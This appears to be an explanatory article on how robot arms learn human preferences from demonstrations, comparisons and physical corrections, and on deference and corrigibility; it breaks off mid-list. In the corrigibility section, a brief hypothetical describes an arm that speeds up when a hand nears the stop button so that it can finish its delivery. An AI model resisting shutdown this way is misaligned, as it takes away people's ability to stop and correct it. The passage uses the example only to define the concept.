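# How robots infer human preferences and defer to people

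## What a robot must learn about people, and what it means to defer

Robots that work near people have to learn what those people want, mostly from limited evidence such as a short request, a demonstration, a choice between two options or a push on the robot's arm. They also have to let people correct or stop them, even when the robot's own estimate of what a person wants favors a different action. These problems overlap, since someone who pushes the arm is giving evidence of what they want and also demanding that the arm move. Research on both problems draws on machine learning, control engineering and decision theory.

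A robot arm is fixed to a table, with a mug of coffee at one end, a person at the other, and an open laptop between them. The person says "bring me the coffee". The robot can infer from this roughly where the mug should end up, but almost nothing else. The arm could pass over the laptop or go round it, carry the mug high or low, move fast or slowly, and stop well short of the person's hands or right beside them. Most people would go round the laptop and slow down near the person, but few would think to mention this when asking for the coffee, so the robot has to get that knowledge some other way.

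Roboticists describe the problem with a small vocabulary. A *trajectory* is the sequence of positions and actions a robot goes through, or plans to go through. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about, such as the tilt of the mug or its distance from the laptop. A *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour, and here it stands for the robot's estimate of what the person wants. Often it is a weighted sum of features, in which case the weights carry the preference. Suppose the straight route takes 3 seconds and passes 5 cm from the laptop, while the detour takes 5 seconds and keeps 30 cm away. If each centimetre of clearance is worth 0.08 points to this person and each second costs 0.5, the detour gains 2 points on clearance, loses 1 on time, and comes out 1 point ahead. (The numbers are invented, and a real system would use more features.)

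The robot does not know the weights, so it keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each reward function or goal it considers possible. When the person does something, the robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the person's action would be if that candidate were true, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The robot needs a model of how people choose to do this.

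People don't choose perfectly. They get distracted, misjudge distances, or hardly care whether the coffee takes three seconds or five. The usual allowance for this is the *noisily rational* model, also called Boltzmann-rational after a formula of the same shape in statistical physics. It assumes that people choose better options more often but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each option's probability is its exp(β × reward) divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options. The *rationality parameter* β is the robot's assumption about how reliably a person picks the better option. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the difference in reward. The detour is 1 point better, so at β = 1 the model gives it a probability of e / (e + 1), about 73%. At β = 0 the probability is 50%, and at β = 5 it is above 99%.

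The robot can use the formula in reverse, to infer a person's preferences from their choices. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the person values the detour 1 point more than the straight route or 1 point less. If the person then guides the arm by hand along the detour, the robot's belief that they prefer the detour rises from 50% to 73% at β = 1. A second detour raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. If the designer had set β to 5, a single detour would have raised it above 99%. A higher β therefore makes the robot grow confident faster. Choices alone do not determine β, because doubling every reward while halving β leaves every prediction the same.

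*Inverse reinforcement learning* means finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine finds, by trial and error, behaviour that scores well. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse problem for linear control systems in 1964. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the learning problem under its present name in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it. They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is the problem's main difficulty. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every trajectory then scores the same. Under the noisily rational model, five detours in a row count against that answer, because a person with zero reward for everything would take the detour only half the time. But the model still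 leaves more ordinary ambiguities, since someone who steers the mug round the laptop may be protecting the laptop or keeping the mug clear of a loose cable beside it.

### Deference, obedience and corrigibility

*Obedience* means doing as told. It requires no estimate of what anyone wants: a factory arm that replays a stored program is perfectly obedient.

*Deference* means letting a person's instruction, correction or stop decide in place of the robot's own estimate. It can be observed only when the two disagree. Suppose that after a week of deliveries the arm assigns a 95% probability to "this person prefers the detour", and today the person pushes it toward the straight route. The arm defers if it yields, but not if it treats the push as a disturbance and returns to the detour, however good its estimate was. Deference in this sense doesn't require learning. An arm that yields today and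 takes the detour again tomorrow has still deferred today, though the repeated detour would annoy the person.

A robot is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. A corrigible robot can still refuse a task. If someone tells the arm to pour the coffee over the keyboard, it might decline and remain corrigible, so long as it does nothing to keep the person from switching it off or rewriting its instructions. A robot can also obey orders without being corrigible. For example, an arm might fetch every cup on command but speed up whenever a hand moves toward the stop button, because a stop would leave the delivery unfinished.

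These distinctions matter for design because the properties have different sources. An engineer can build a stop that works whatever the robot has learned, or can give the robot a reason to accept the stop: its belief about the person might be wrong. The second approach belongs to the *assistance game*, a model in which the person and the robot share one reward function that only the person knows.

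### The layers of a present-day robot

Robots in 2026 generally divide the work of maintaining the belief, planning the trajectory and moving the arm, although the vocabulary above suggests that a single program does all three. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a framework from the group Grid Robotics, distinguishes three functional layers and a monitor that runs alongside them.

System 2, the top layer, is a large general-purpose model together with the software that gives it memory, tools and checks on results. It interprets the request, plans the steps and assesses whether each step worked. System 1 supplies skills, many of which come from a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motion. System 0 is the fast motor control that tracks the commanded motion and keeps the body stable. The layers are defined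 by function, so a single model may fill several roles. System 2 can also send targets directly to System 0, or write a short program that does the job of a skill.

The layers run at very different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's humanoid, in which the action network issues new joint targets 200 times a second and the layer beneath it handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, while a slower model reasons about scenes and language. A mug travelling at half a metre per second moves half a millimetre during one cycle of the fastest layer. If the slower model takes a second to reason, the mug moves half a metre, which could be most of the way across the table.

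Google DeepMind's robots use a similar split. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that plans tasks and talks with people, and a vision-language-action model that produces the movement. The reasoning model can refuse an unsafe call to a tool, ask for human help when it is uncertain, and bring the robot to a halt if someone comes too close. (A newer version of the movement model followed in November, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented as more dexterous, reliable and safe.)

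Preferences enter this structure in more than one place. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* puts known preferences at the top, where System 2 combines a request with stored context, such as a record of where a particular cup belongs. "Keep drinks away from the laptop" is easy to store there as a sentence. How much to slow down near a hand, or how level to hold the mug, is harder to put into words, and a vision-language-action model learns much of that from its training examples. Such a model usually has no list of preference weights that anyone could read or adjust. The explicit reward function of the preference-learning literature is therefore either an extra component that a designer has to add or a description of what the network does implicitly.

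Most of these networks also stop learning once they are in use. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, finds that developers typically train the models in advance and then freeze them. The survey separates a fast loop, lasting milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts with everything fixed, from a slow loop, lasting hours to months, in which its software may change. It also reports a trend toward putting such changes into small, reversible modules and leaving the main network alone. In the mug example, a push on Tuesday afternoon will therefore probably not alter the main network by that evening. For the robot to remember the push, the lesson has to be stored in System 2's memory or in a small separate model of this person's preferences.

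A stop takes another path in the Grid Robotics framework, where a real-time event monitor watches the user, the robot's body and the surroundings at a high rate. When something needs an immediate response, such as a sudden command or a person entering the workspace, the monitor applies rules fixed in advance and makes System 0 slow or stop the motion without waiting for System 2. The reasoning model works out afterwards what the interruption meant. In the framework's example, a robot is grasping a red cup when the user calls out that they wanted the blue one. The monitor interrupts System 2, which asks for the grasp to be paused or cancelled. That request alone doesn't confirm that the robot has stopped, so before it reaches for the blue cup, the software has to check that the old motion has ended and that the body is holding itself in a suitable position. System 0 carries out the stop even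 when a higher system decides on it, and halting a body that is moving, carrying a load or balancing is a separate problem.

A reasoning model that halts for people is useful, but it is not enough to rely on alone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that this behaviour in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In industrial practice, a safety-rated function is one whose builder has shown that it fails less often than a set limit, and there is no settled way to show this for a large neural network. The company's advice to developers in the model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reflects this gap. It recommends a reasoning model to judge whether a task is sensible, low-level controllers to handle collisions, balance and force, and, beneath both, safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. A familiar example of such a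 mechanism is an emergency-stop circuit, which works the same way whatever the robot has concluded about the routes a person prefers.

### Robots in shared spaces by late 2026

Most robots in service were still not of this layered kind. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that most deployed robots are single-purpose industrial units that repeat one task, such as painting cars. Outside the factory, the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales at almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million consumer robots, chiefly household machines. Those figures cover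 a sample of 238 suppliers, so they are not industry totals. Full-size humanoids came to about 7,000, and most of their current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator. *What “Safe Robot” Means* cites about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, but these are counted on a different basis from the federation's figure and don't form a series with it. Robots had entered homes by the tens of millions, but mainly as simple domestic appliances, and general-purpose machines that could be trusted with everyday tasks were still rare.

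Having a body adds three difficulties to the problem of learning what people want. The first is harm that nobody can undo, such as a scalded hand or a soaked laptop. Even a reliable robot makes many mistakes over time. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 errors in 10,000 movements. The second is time pressure. A correction may be useful for only a fraction of a second, and the mug keeps moving while the robot computes what to do. The third is the presence of people who never agreed to take part. A *bystander* is a person in the robot's space who is not its user and has given it no instruction, such as a colleague who sits down beside the laptop while the arm is halfway across the table.

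## Learning preferences from demonstrations and comparisons

Before the first delivery, the person can teach the arm. They can guide it by hand as it moves the mug across the table, or steer it with a controller, and the recorded motion is a *demonstration*. They can also watch two motions on a screen and pick the one they like better, which is a *comparison*. The robot can use both as evidence to update the same belief about the weights in the person's reward function.

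Demonstrations are the more obvious way to teach a robot, but they are hard to give well. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) pointed out that people struggle to demonstrate the motion they want on an arm with many joints, or even to score a given motion. People also don't always want what they demonstrate. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they themselves drive. Sadigh and colleagues used comparisons instead, and had the learning program generate the pairs of motions. The person only has to recognise the better motion, but each answer carries little information, at most one bit for a choice between two.

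### The teaching loop

Bıyık and colleagues therefore take demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. They call the procedure DemPref, and Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, described an earlier version. The person gives a few demonstrations. The robot reduces each trajectory ξ to a list of feature totals, written Φ(ξ), such as the clearance from the laptop and the time taken. The trajectory's reward is the weighted sum of these totals, written w · Φ(ξ). The noisily rational model then gives a first belief over the weights:

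b(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · [Φ(ξ₁) + Φ(ξ₂) + …])

Here P(w) is the belief before any teaching, and ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on are the demonstrations. Weightings under which the demonstrated motions score well gain probability. (Strictly, the probability of each demonstration also has a divisor, the sum of the same exponential over every motion the arm could have made. An arm has far too many possible motions to add up, and this formula leaves the divisor out.)

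Next the robot shows the person two trajectories, records which one they pick, and updates its belief about their preferences by Bayes' rule. It then repeats this with a new pair. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the robot gains the most information when demonstrations come before comparisons. The robot cannot control what a demonstration covers, but it uses its current belief to choose each pair, so a more accurate belief helps it choose more informative pairs.

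The coffee example has two routes, a straight one (3 seconds, 5 cm from the laptop) and a detour (5 seconds, 30 cm). After the demonstrations, the robot might consider two weightings equally likely. The careful person's weighting, used in that example, subtracts 0.5 points per second and adds 0.08 per centimetre of clearance, so they would pick the detour 73% of the time at β = 1. The hurried person's weighting has the same time penalty but adds only 0.02 per centimetre. This puts the detour half a point behind the straight route, so they would pick it 38% of the time. If the person picks the detour, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each weighting, 0.5, by the probability of that choice under it, 0.73 or 0.38. After rescaling, the probability that the person is careful is 66%. If they pick the straight route instead, it is 30%.

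Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied how far each kind of feedback narrows down the weights when the teacher makes no errors. With a budget of five pieces of feedback in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed them most, because each one implies that the demonstrated path is better than every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them most, since they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. Larian and colleagues also proved that a single environment can leave an ambiguity that no amount of feedback removes. The loose cable beside the laptop creates this kind of ambiguity. As long as it stays there, every route that avoids one also avoids the other, so the person would have to rearrange the table to teach the arm which of them matters.

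Their experiments also show that comparisons can easily be uninformative. In a grid world with lava to avoid, two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so the learner could infer nothing about the most important feature from many of the answers.

### Choosing the question

A robot can avoid that waste by choosing which pairs to show. Sadigh and colleagues used a rule called *volume removal*, which selects for the pair whose answer should eliminate the most weightings. In effect, it favours pairs for which the robot's prediction is closest to an even split. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule gives its top rating to a pair of identical motions, because they split the prediction exactly evenly, even though the answer gives no information about what the person wants. The rule had worked in earlier experiments only because the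 search for the best pair tended to stop early, at a pair that the rule rated lower but that taught the robot more.

*Asking Easy Questions* replaced volume removal with *information gain*, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty:

I(w; q | Q) = H(w | Q) − E[H(w | q, Q)]

Q is the pair on offer, q is the person's answer, and E is the average over the answers the person might give. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The formula therefore takes the robot's uncertainty about the weights before the answer and subtracts the uncertainty it expects to have left afterwards. The same quantity has a second form, which is easier to interpret:

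I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)]

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the person's answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weightings the robot considers possible. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

In the coffee example, the robot starts out undecided between the careful and the hurried weighting, again with β = 1. The table illustrates the difference with three pairs the robot could offer.

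| Pair on offer | Careful person picks the wider route | Hurried person picks the wider route | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s at 5 cm, or 5 s at 30 cm | 73% | 38% | 0.09 bits |
| 3 s at 5 cm, or 8 s at 55 cm | 82% | 18% | 0.31 bits |
| 5 s at 30 cm, or 5.1 s at 31 cm | 51% | 49% | under 0.001 bits |

Volume removal rates the last two pairs as equally good because the robot's prediction is 50–50 for both. Information gain picks the pair with the exaggerated detour, which is more than three times as informative as the original pair, even though few people would want a mug to take eight seconds. In simulation, learning was faster with questions chosen by information gain than with those chosen by volume removal, and people who tried both kinds on a real Fetch robot found the information-gain questions easier to answer.

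Questions also take up the person's time. *Asking Easy Questions* subtracts a penalty from each pair's information gain, based for example on how long the pair takes to answer. The robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining pair.

Late in teaching, a robot that chooses pairs purely for information gain keeps learning, but the person sees no improvement. The pairs whose answers are hardest to predict are those the robot's estimate scores as equal, and these motions are often mediocre. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared information gain with CMA-ES-IG, a search method that draws candidates from around the motions a person has already ranked highly and keeps those that differ most from each other. Fourteen people used both methods, along with a plainer version of the search, to teach a robot arm how to hand over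 a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small social robot how to gesture. On average, they ranked CMA-ES-IG first and information gain last. In simulation, though, information gain gave the more accurate estimate with four or eight features and the less accurate one with 16 or 32. It remains a good choice for delivering a mug when there are only a handful of features and the person doesn't mind seeing some odd motions.

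### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

People can't attend to everything at once while guiding an arm. Someone may steer the mug carefully round the laptop without thinking about how close it passes to the person at the end of the table. The robot has no reason to treat the demonstrator's preference about that distance as unknown. If the demonstrated routes happened to pass close by, this counts in the belief formula as evidence that the demonstrator likes it, and the robot then has to use its first few comparisons to correct the mistake.

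*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) proposes a remedy. Its main example is a robot carrying a mug of coffee near a laptop and a person. The robot first sorts the features into three groups. A test from earlier work, based on variance in the demonstrations, separates the features the person taught well from those they neglected, and a language model picks out features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then summarises its belief as a bell curve over the weights and edits it group by group. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, flattens its belief about the distance to the person so that it favours no weight over another, and holds the weight on the distance to the apple close to zero.

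After that, ordinary information gain determines which pairs to compare. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the distance to the person, so the most informative pairs differ in that distance.

Before the comparisons, the robot also explains that it is uncertain about the distance to the person, and asks the person to focus on that feature. When it interprets the answers, it sets β to zero for every other feature, so each choice counts as evidence only about that distance.

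Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm in two scenes. In one, the arm carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. In the other, it carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person, beneath a rack. Each scene has four features that matter and four distracting objects. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, then answered comparison questions. They scored the method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories the robot ranked highest.

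Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. The biggest gap, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. But the method depends on the initial sorting. If the robot wrongly decides that the person neglected a feature, it discards a good estimate and has to learn it again.

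Twelve people then took part in a user study of the coffee scene, shown on a screen. Each person tried both the standard and the edited belief, with and without the explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten comparisons for a robot whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for one whose demonstrations had neglected the person. The edited belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and using both improved it most. With the explanation, participants found the questions easier and understood their purpose better. Their workload, measured with a standard NASA questionnaire, fell from about 25 to about 17 points out of 100.

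Even so, participants did not clearly prefer it. Their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant difference, and one participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. The simulations suggest that such balancing is useful. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, explained questions helped at first and then made the results worse, because answers about a single feature don't show how to trade it off against the rest.

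The study was a fairly easy test. Merker and colleagues told the participants what the robot should do (keep the mug upright and low, and away from the laptop and the person), took the flawed demonstrations from a simulated teacher, and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. People can evidently convey a goal they have been given in ten answers. The study did not address the harder question of whether the method works as well for people's own preferences, which they may never have put into words.

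Another reason to use comparisons instead of further demonstrations is that they may take less effort. Merker and colleagues compared these participants with twelve people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot arm by hand. Those who answered comparisons reported far less physical demand (3.8 points versus 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

A real robot arm also ran the resulting motions, carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had not accounted for the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to it after ten comparisons, while the edited belief produced routes that kept clear of it.

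### Preferences in vision-language-action models

All of this assumes a reward function with a readable weight for each feature. A vision-language-action model normally has no such function, so a developer has to build preferences into the model's training or instructions.

One approach is to fine-tune the network, which means training it further, on trajectories that people preferred and trajectories that they rejected. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original network as a reference. For each trajectory, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the new network divided by its probability under the reference. Training then adjusts the new network to make the person's recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula:

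P(preferred over rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]))

where c is a constant that the developer sets. This is the noisily rational model for two options, with r in place of the reward. The network becomes more likely to produce the preferred motion and less likely to produce the rejected one, and nobody has to learn a separate reward function. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, list GRAPE and APO among the methods that bring preference optimisation to vision-language-action models.

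Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, compared several such methods on real robots that fold clothes. Their networks were diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a motion step by step and take no spoken or written instructions, but the training problem is much the same. For each of nine combinations of garment and folding style, they collected 60 demonstrations of the preferred style and 60 of a rejected one. Their method, RKO, labels each demonstration as good or bad without pairing them up, and gives extra weight to good and bad examples that look alike. It beat a network trained only on the preferred demonstrations in all nine cases. Plain DPO did worse than that baseline in four of the nine. Each result comes from ten runs that varied widely, so the ranking among the preference methods is uncertain.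 Moletta and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that RKO is better than the baseline on trousers, and a 70% probability on sleeves.

Fine-tuning of this kind leaves the robot with a single preferred way of doing the task, but a user may want it to keep well clear of the laptop today and take the quick route tomorrow. The alternative is to *condition* the network on a named style. Each training demonstration comes with a label, such as "grasp low" or "grasp high", and the user later adds the label to the instruction. Either style is correct when the user asks for it. However, someone has to label the demonstrations for every new task.

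Hong and colleagues introduced a method called Self-Labeled Preference Transfer in October 2026. A network first trains on labelled demonstrations of some source tasks, learning to act in a named style and to recognise the style of a recorded demonstration. The developers then freeze a copy of the recogniser and use it to label demonstrations of a new task. Finally, they fine-tune the acting part of the network on those demonstrations and their inferred labels.

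One experiment on a real robot arm transferred a preference for passing near to or far from an obstacle from pick-and-place to pushing a bowl, and a preference for direct or bank shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials. A network fine-tuned on the same new demonstrations without labels did so in 21, about what a robot would score by ignoring the request, since there were two styles to choose from. The two methods completed the task in 38 and 36 trials respectively, so measuring task success alone would have missed the difference in style.

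In ablations, Hong and colleagues removed or altered parts of the method. On two simulated tasks, the network followed the requested style 80% and 88% of the time before it had seen any demonstrations of the new task, although it often failed at the task itself. Fine-tuning without labels lowered those rates to 52% and 50%. Fine-tuning with the inferred labels kept them at 83% and 90%, but shuffling those labels lowered them to about half. Ordinary fine-tuning on a new task can therefore erase a preference the robot had learned to respect. The method has limits: the list of styles is fixed in advance, the experiments mostly offered two styles at a time, and the demonstrations of the new task must already contain both.

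Without such training, current models mostly ignore preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark of 312 tasks that scores preference satisfaction separately from task success. Its 37 preferences cover how the robot moves (keeping away from a certain object), how it carries out a skill (picking up a mug by its handle) and what it can infer from a user's profile (putting the mug on a coaster for someone who likes to protect table surfaces). Each run gets a satisfaction grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task gets 0.

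The strongest of the six models tested without preference training was Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a preference about motion, but its average satisfaction was only 24.4%, the score it would get if every completed run earned the lowest grade above zero.

In scenes the model had trained on, fine-tuning on demonstrations raised average preference satisfaction to 82.5% across all types of preference. Satisfaction fell to 28.4% when the tasks and preferences were the same but the layout was unfamiliar. A model that had learned two preferences separately scored 25% when it had to satisfy both at once. When a preference conflicted with the task itself, the model completed the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29%, and did neither in 37.5%.

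Li and colleagues also tested hints in place of explicit preferences, such as a remark that the mug had just come out of the microwave and was too hot to touch. The model fine-tuned only on preference data scored 42.6% for satisfaction on such prompts. Adding ordinary demonstrations to the fine-tuning data raised this to 70.1% but cut task success with motion preferences from 90% to 67%. For the coffee arm, the drop in unfamiliar layouts is probably the most worrying of these results, since people often move their laptops.

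### Hand-written features and their limits

A robot with hand-written features can learn from very little data. Merker and colleagues needed ten demonstrations and about as many comparisons, whereas Moletta and colleagues collected 120 demonstrations for each folding style, and Hong and colleagues used 100 for each new task even after training on the source tasks. The problems differ, since a cloth-folding network also has to learn how to fold. An engineer can also inspect the weights, such as the value the robot assigns to a centimetre of laptop clearance, and correct any that are absurd. Because the features have names, the robot can tell the person which one it is unsure about.

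But someone has to write the list of features, and each feature only approximates what people care about. In the kitchen test, the stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop. A stove is large, so the knife could pass close to its edge and still be measured as comfortably far away. Longer lists also make each question slower to choose. In the tests by Dennler and colleagues, choosing a question by information gain took 0.4 seconds with four features and more than six seconds with 32.

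A network can learn the features instead. For the handover task, Dennler and colleagues trained one to compress each of 1,000 sample motions into four numbers, and the robot learned people's preferences over those numbers. Nobody has to list the features, but the numbers have no names, so the robot can't ask a person to pay attention to a particular one.

A hand-written list can also omit a feature that matters to the person. Suppose they like the mug to arrive with its handle toward them, but no feature records the handle's direction. They will keep picking motions that turn the handle toward them, and the robot will either treat those choices as noise or attribute them to another feature that happened to differ, such as the mug's height.

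## Learning from corrections, takeovers and stops

Demonstrations and comparisons teach the arm before it sets off, but people also push robots that are already moving. For decades, engineers mostly treated such a push as a disturbance: the robot should respond safely and then carry on. The most common response, as Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe it, is *impedance control*. The arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path:

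motor command = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the strength of the damping. Someone who sees the mug heading over the laptop can push it aside, and the arm gives way for as long as they hold it. If they let go before the mug is past the laptop, the spring pulls the arm back to its planned path and the mug passes over the laptop anyway. They will have to push it aside again on the next delivery.

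### Treating a push as evidence

In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed instead that a robot treat a push as evidence that its reward function is wrong, because people usually push a robot when it is doing something they consider wrong. Their robot arm still yields like a spring, but it also learns from the push and changes its plan during the delivery.

The robot first estimates what motion the person wants. A push acts at one point on the path, and moving that point alone would put a kink in the motion. The robot therefore spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring points and leaves the two ends of the path where they were. It then totals the features along the planned trajectory and along this corrected one, and shifts its weights by a fraction of the difference:

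new weights = old weights + α × (corrected features − planned features)

The constant α sets the size of the step. Finally, the robot replans with the new weights. In the coffee example, let α be 0.2. Suppose the push cuts the time the mug spends over the laptop from 2.0 to 0.5 seconds. The change is −1.5, so the weight on that feature moves from −0.2 to −0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.5.

That is enough to change the route. Suppose a detour that avoids the laptop entirely takes 1.5 seconds longer, and the time penalty is 0.5 points per second, as before. The detour then adds a penalty of 0.75 points. Before the push, the penalty for two seconds over the laptop was only 0.4 points, so the robot chose the straight route. After the push, that penalty is 1.0 points, so the robot chooses the detour.

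The rule follows from the noisily rational model. Losey and colleagues look for the weights w that make this quantity as large as possible:

w · [Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)] − |w − w₀|² / (2α)

The first term favours weights under which the corrected motion scores better than the planned one. The second penalises weights far from w₀, the robot's starting estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. A large α means that the robot starts with little confidence in its weights, so a single push can change them a lot.

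To work this quickly, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief over their possible values. In a simulation simple enough to compute both, normalised regret, which measures how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible, was only slightly higher with the single estimate (0.62) than with the full belief (0.55). But a single estimate leaves out how uncertain the robot is, which it would need to choose a good question.

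A simpler robot could adopt the corrected trajectory and leave its weights unchanged. Losey and colleagues simulated this too, with a person who didn't want coffee carried over a laptop. The robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop after four corrections, while the one that only reshaped its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person. Learned weights also apply to other parts of the task, so the robot that has them will avoid a second laptop further along the table.

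Ten people then tried the method on a real seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop, and they had to push it to correct the motion. Compared with plain impedance control, learning reduced the force they used, the time they spent pushing and the robot's error on the feature they were correcting. They rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the arm under impedance control. They did not find it more predictable, and one said that a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode". All ten had technical backgrounds and, as in Merker and colleagues' study of comparisons, the experimenters chose the goal they were teaching.

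### Updating one feature at a time

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints and change only what you intend. Suppose the push that moves the mug off the laptop also tilts it by 0.5 on the robot's scale. The weight on tilt then moves from −1.0 to −1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.9. The robot infers that the person cares slightly less about tilt, which the person didn't mean to suggest and may have to push again to correct.

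Losey and colleagues have the robot assume that a person who pushes it is trying to change only one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight.

| Feature | Planned | After the push | Old weight | New weight, all at once | New weight, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds over the laptop | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
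| Tilt of the mug | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

The engineer has to normalise the features to a common scale before the robot can meaningfully compare which one changed most. The person can still teach several features in one delivery, because the robot chooses again at each moment which feature to learn about. But if the largest change is accidental, the robot learns only about a feature the person didn't mean to correct.

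In simulation, a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup toward their body had to correct the robot at 3.6 time steps on average when it updated one feature at a time, and at 5.2 when it updated all features at once. The results with twelve real people were more mixed. When the robot started with the wrong weights on both the cup's angle and its height above the table, updating one feature at a time gave a more accurate final estimate. When only the height weight was wrong, this method disturbed the correct angle weight less but learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction with this method, and participants felt less need to undo their own corrections. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the two methods. On this evidence, the main benefit of updating one feature at a time is that the robot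 learns fewer wrong lessons from corrections.

### Reading a series of pushes together

A person sometimes needs more than one push to correct a robot. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag toward the wrong part of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push moves that arm toward the right place but squeezes the bag. The second push moves the other arm across and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone will infer that the person doesn't mind a squashed bag. Waiting for the final trajectory doesn't solve the problem either, because the bag is in the right place for part of it and in the right shape for part of it, but may never be both at once. Waiting also means that the robot learns nothing until the task is over.

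Li and colleagues score the whole series. They add up the reward of each intermediate trajectory, giving the recent ones more weight, and subtract a penalty for the effort of all the pushes. For each candidate set of weights, the robot then compares the person's score with the best score that anyone with those preferences could have achieved in the same number of pushes:

P(series | weights) ≈ exp(score of this series − best possible score)

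Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person's two pushes score 9 under both "the bag's shape matters" and "only the destination matters". If the best possible scores are 10 and 12 respectively, the pushes fall short by 1 and 3, which makes them e², or about seven, times more likely under the first. Someone who cared only about the destination would not have used a push to restore the bag.

Nine people corrected the real arms, and the robot had to pick the intended preference from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the whole series of corrections, 53% when it considered only the final trajectory, and 31% when it treated each push separately, which is no better than guessing (33%). In a simpler simulated task with a single robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the whole series. The method's main limitation is that it can only choose from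 a short list of candidates, because finding the best possible score for each is slow and has to be done in advance.

A single robot arm carrying coffee can run into the same problem. Someone might first lift the mug clear of the laptop, which brings it close to their face, and then push it away from themselves. The first correction makes sense only in light of the second.

### One learner for three kinds of feedback

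A correction resembles both of the earlier kinds of feedback. Like a demonstration, it shows a good motion, and like a comparison, it ranks one motion above another. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use this overlap to train a single reward function on all three. They turn every input into pairs, with a better motion in each:

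- A demonstration ranks above slightly distorted copies of itself.
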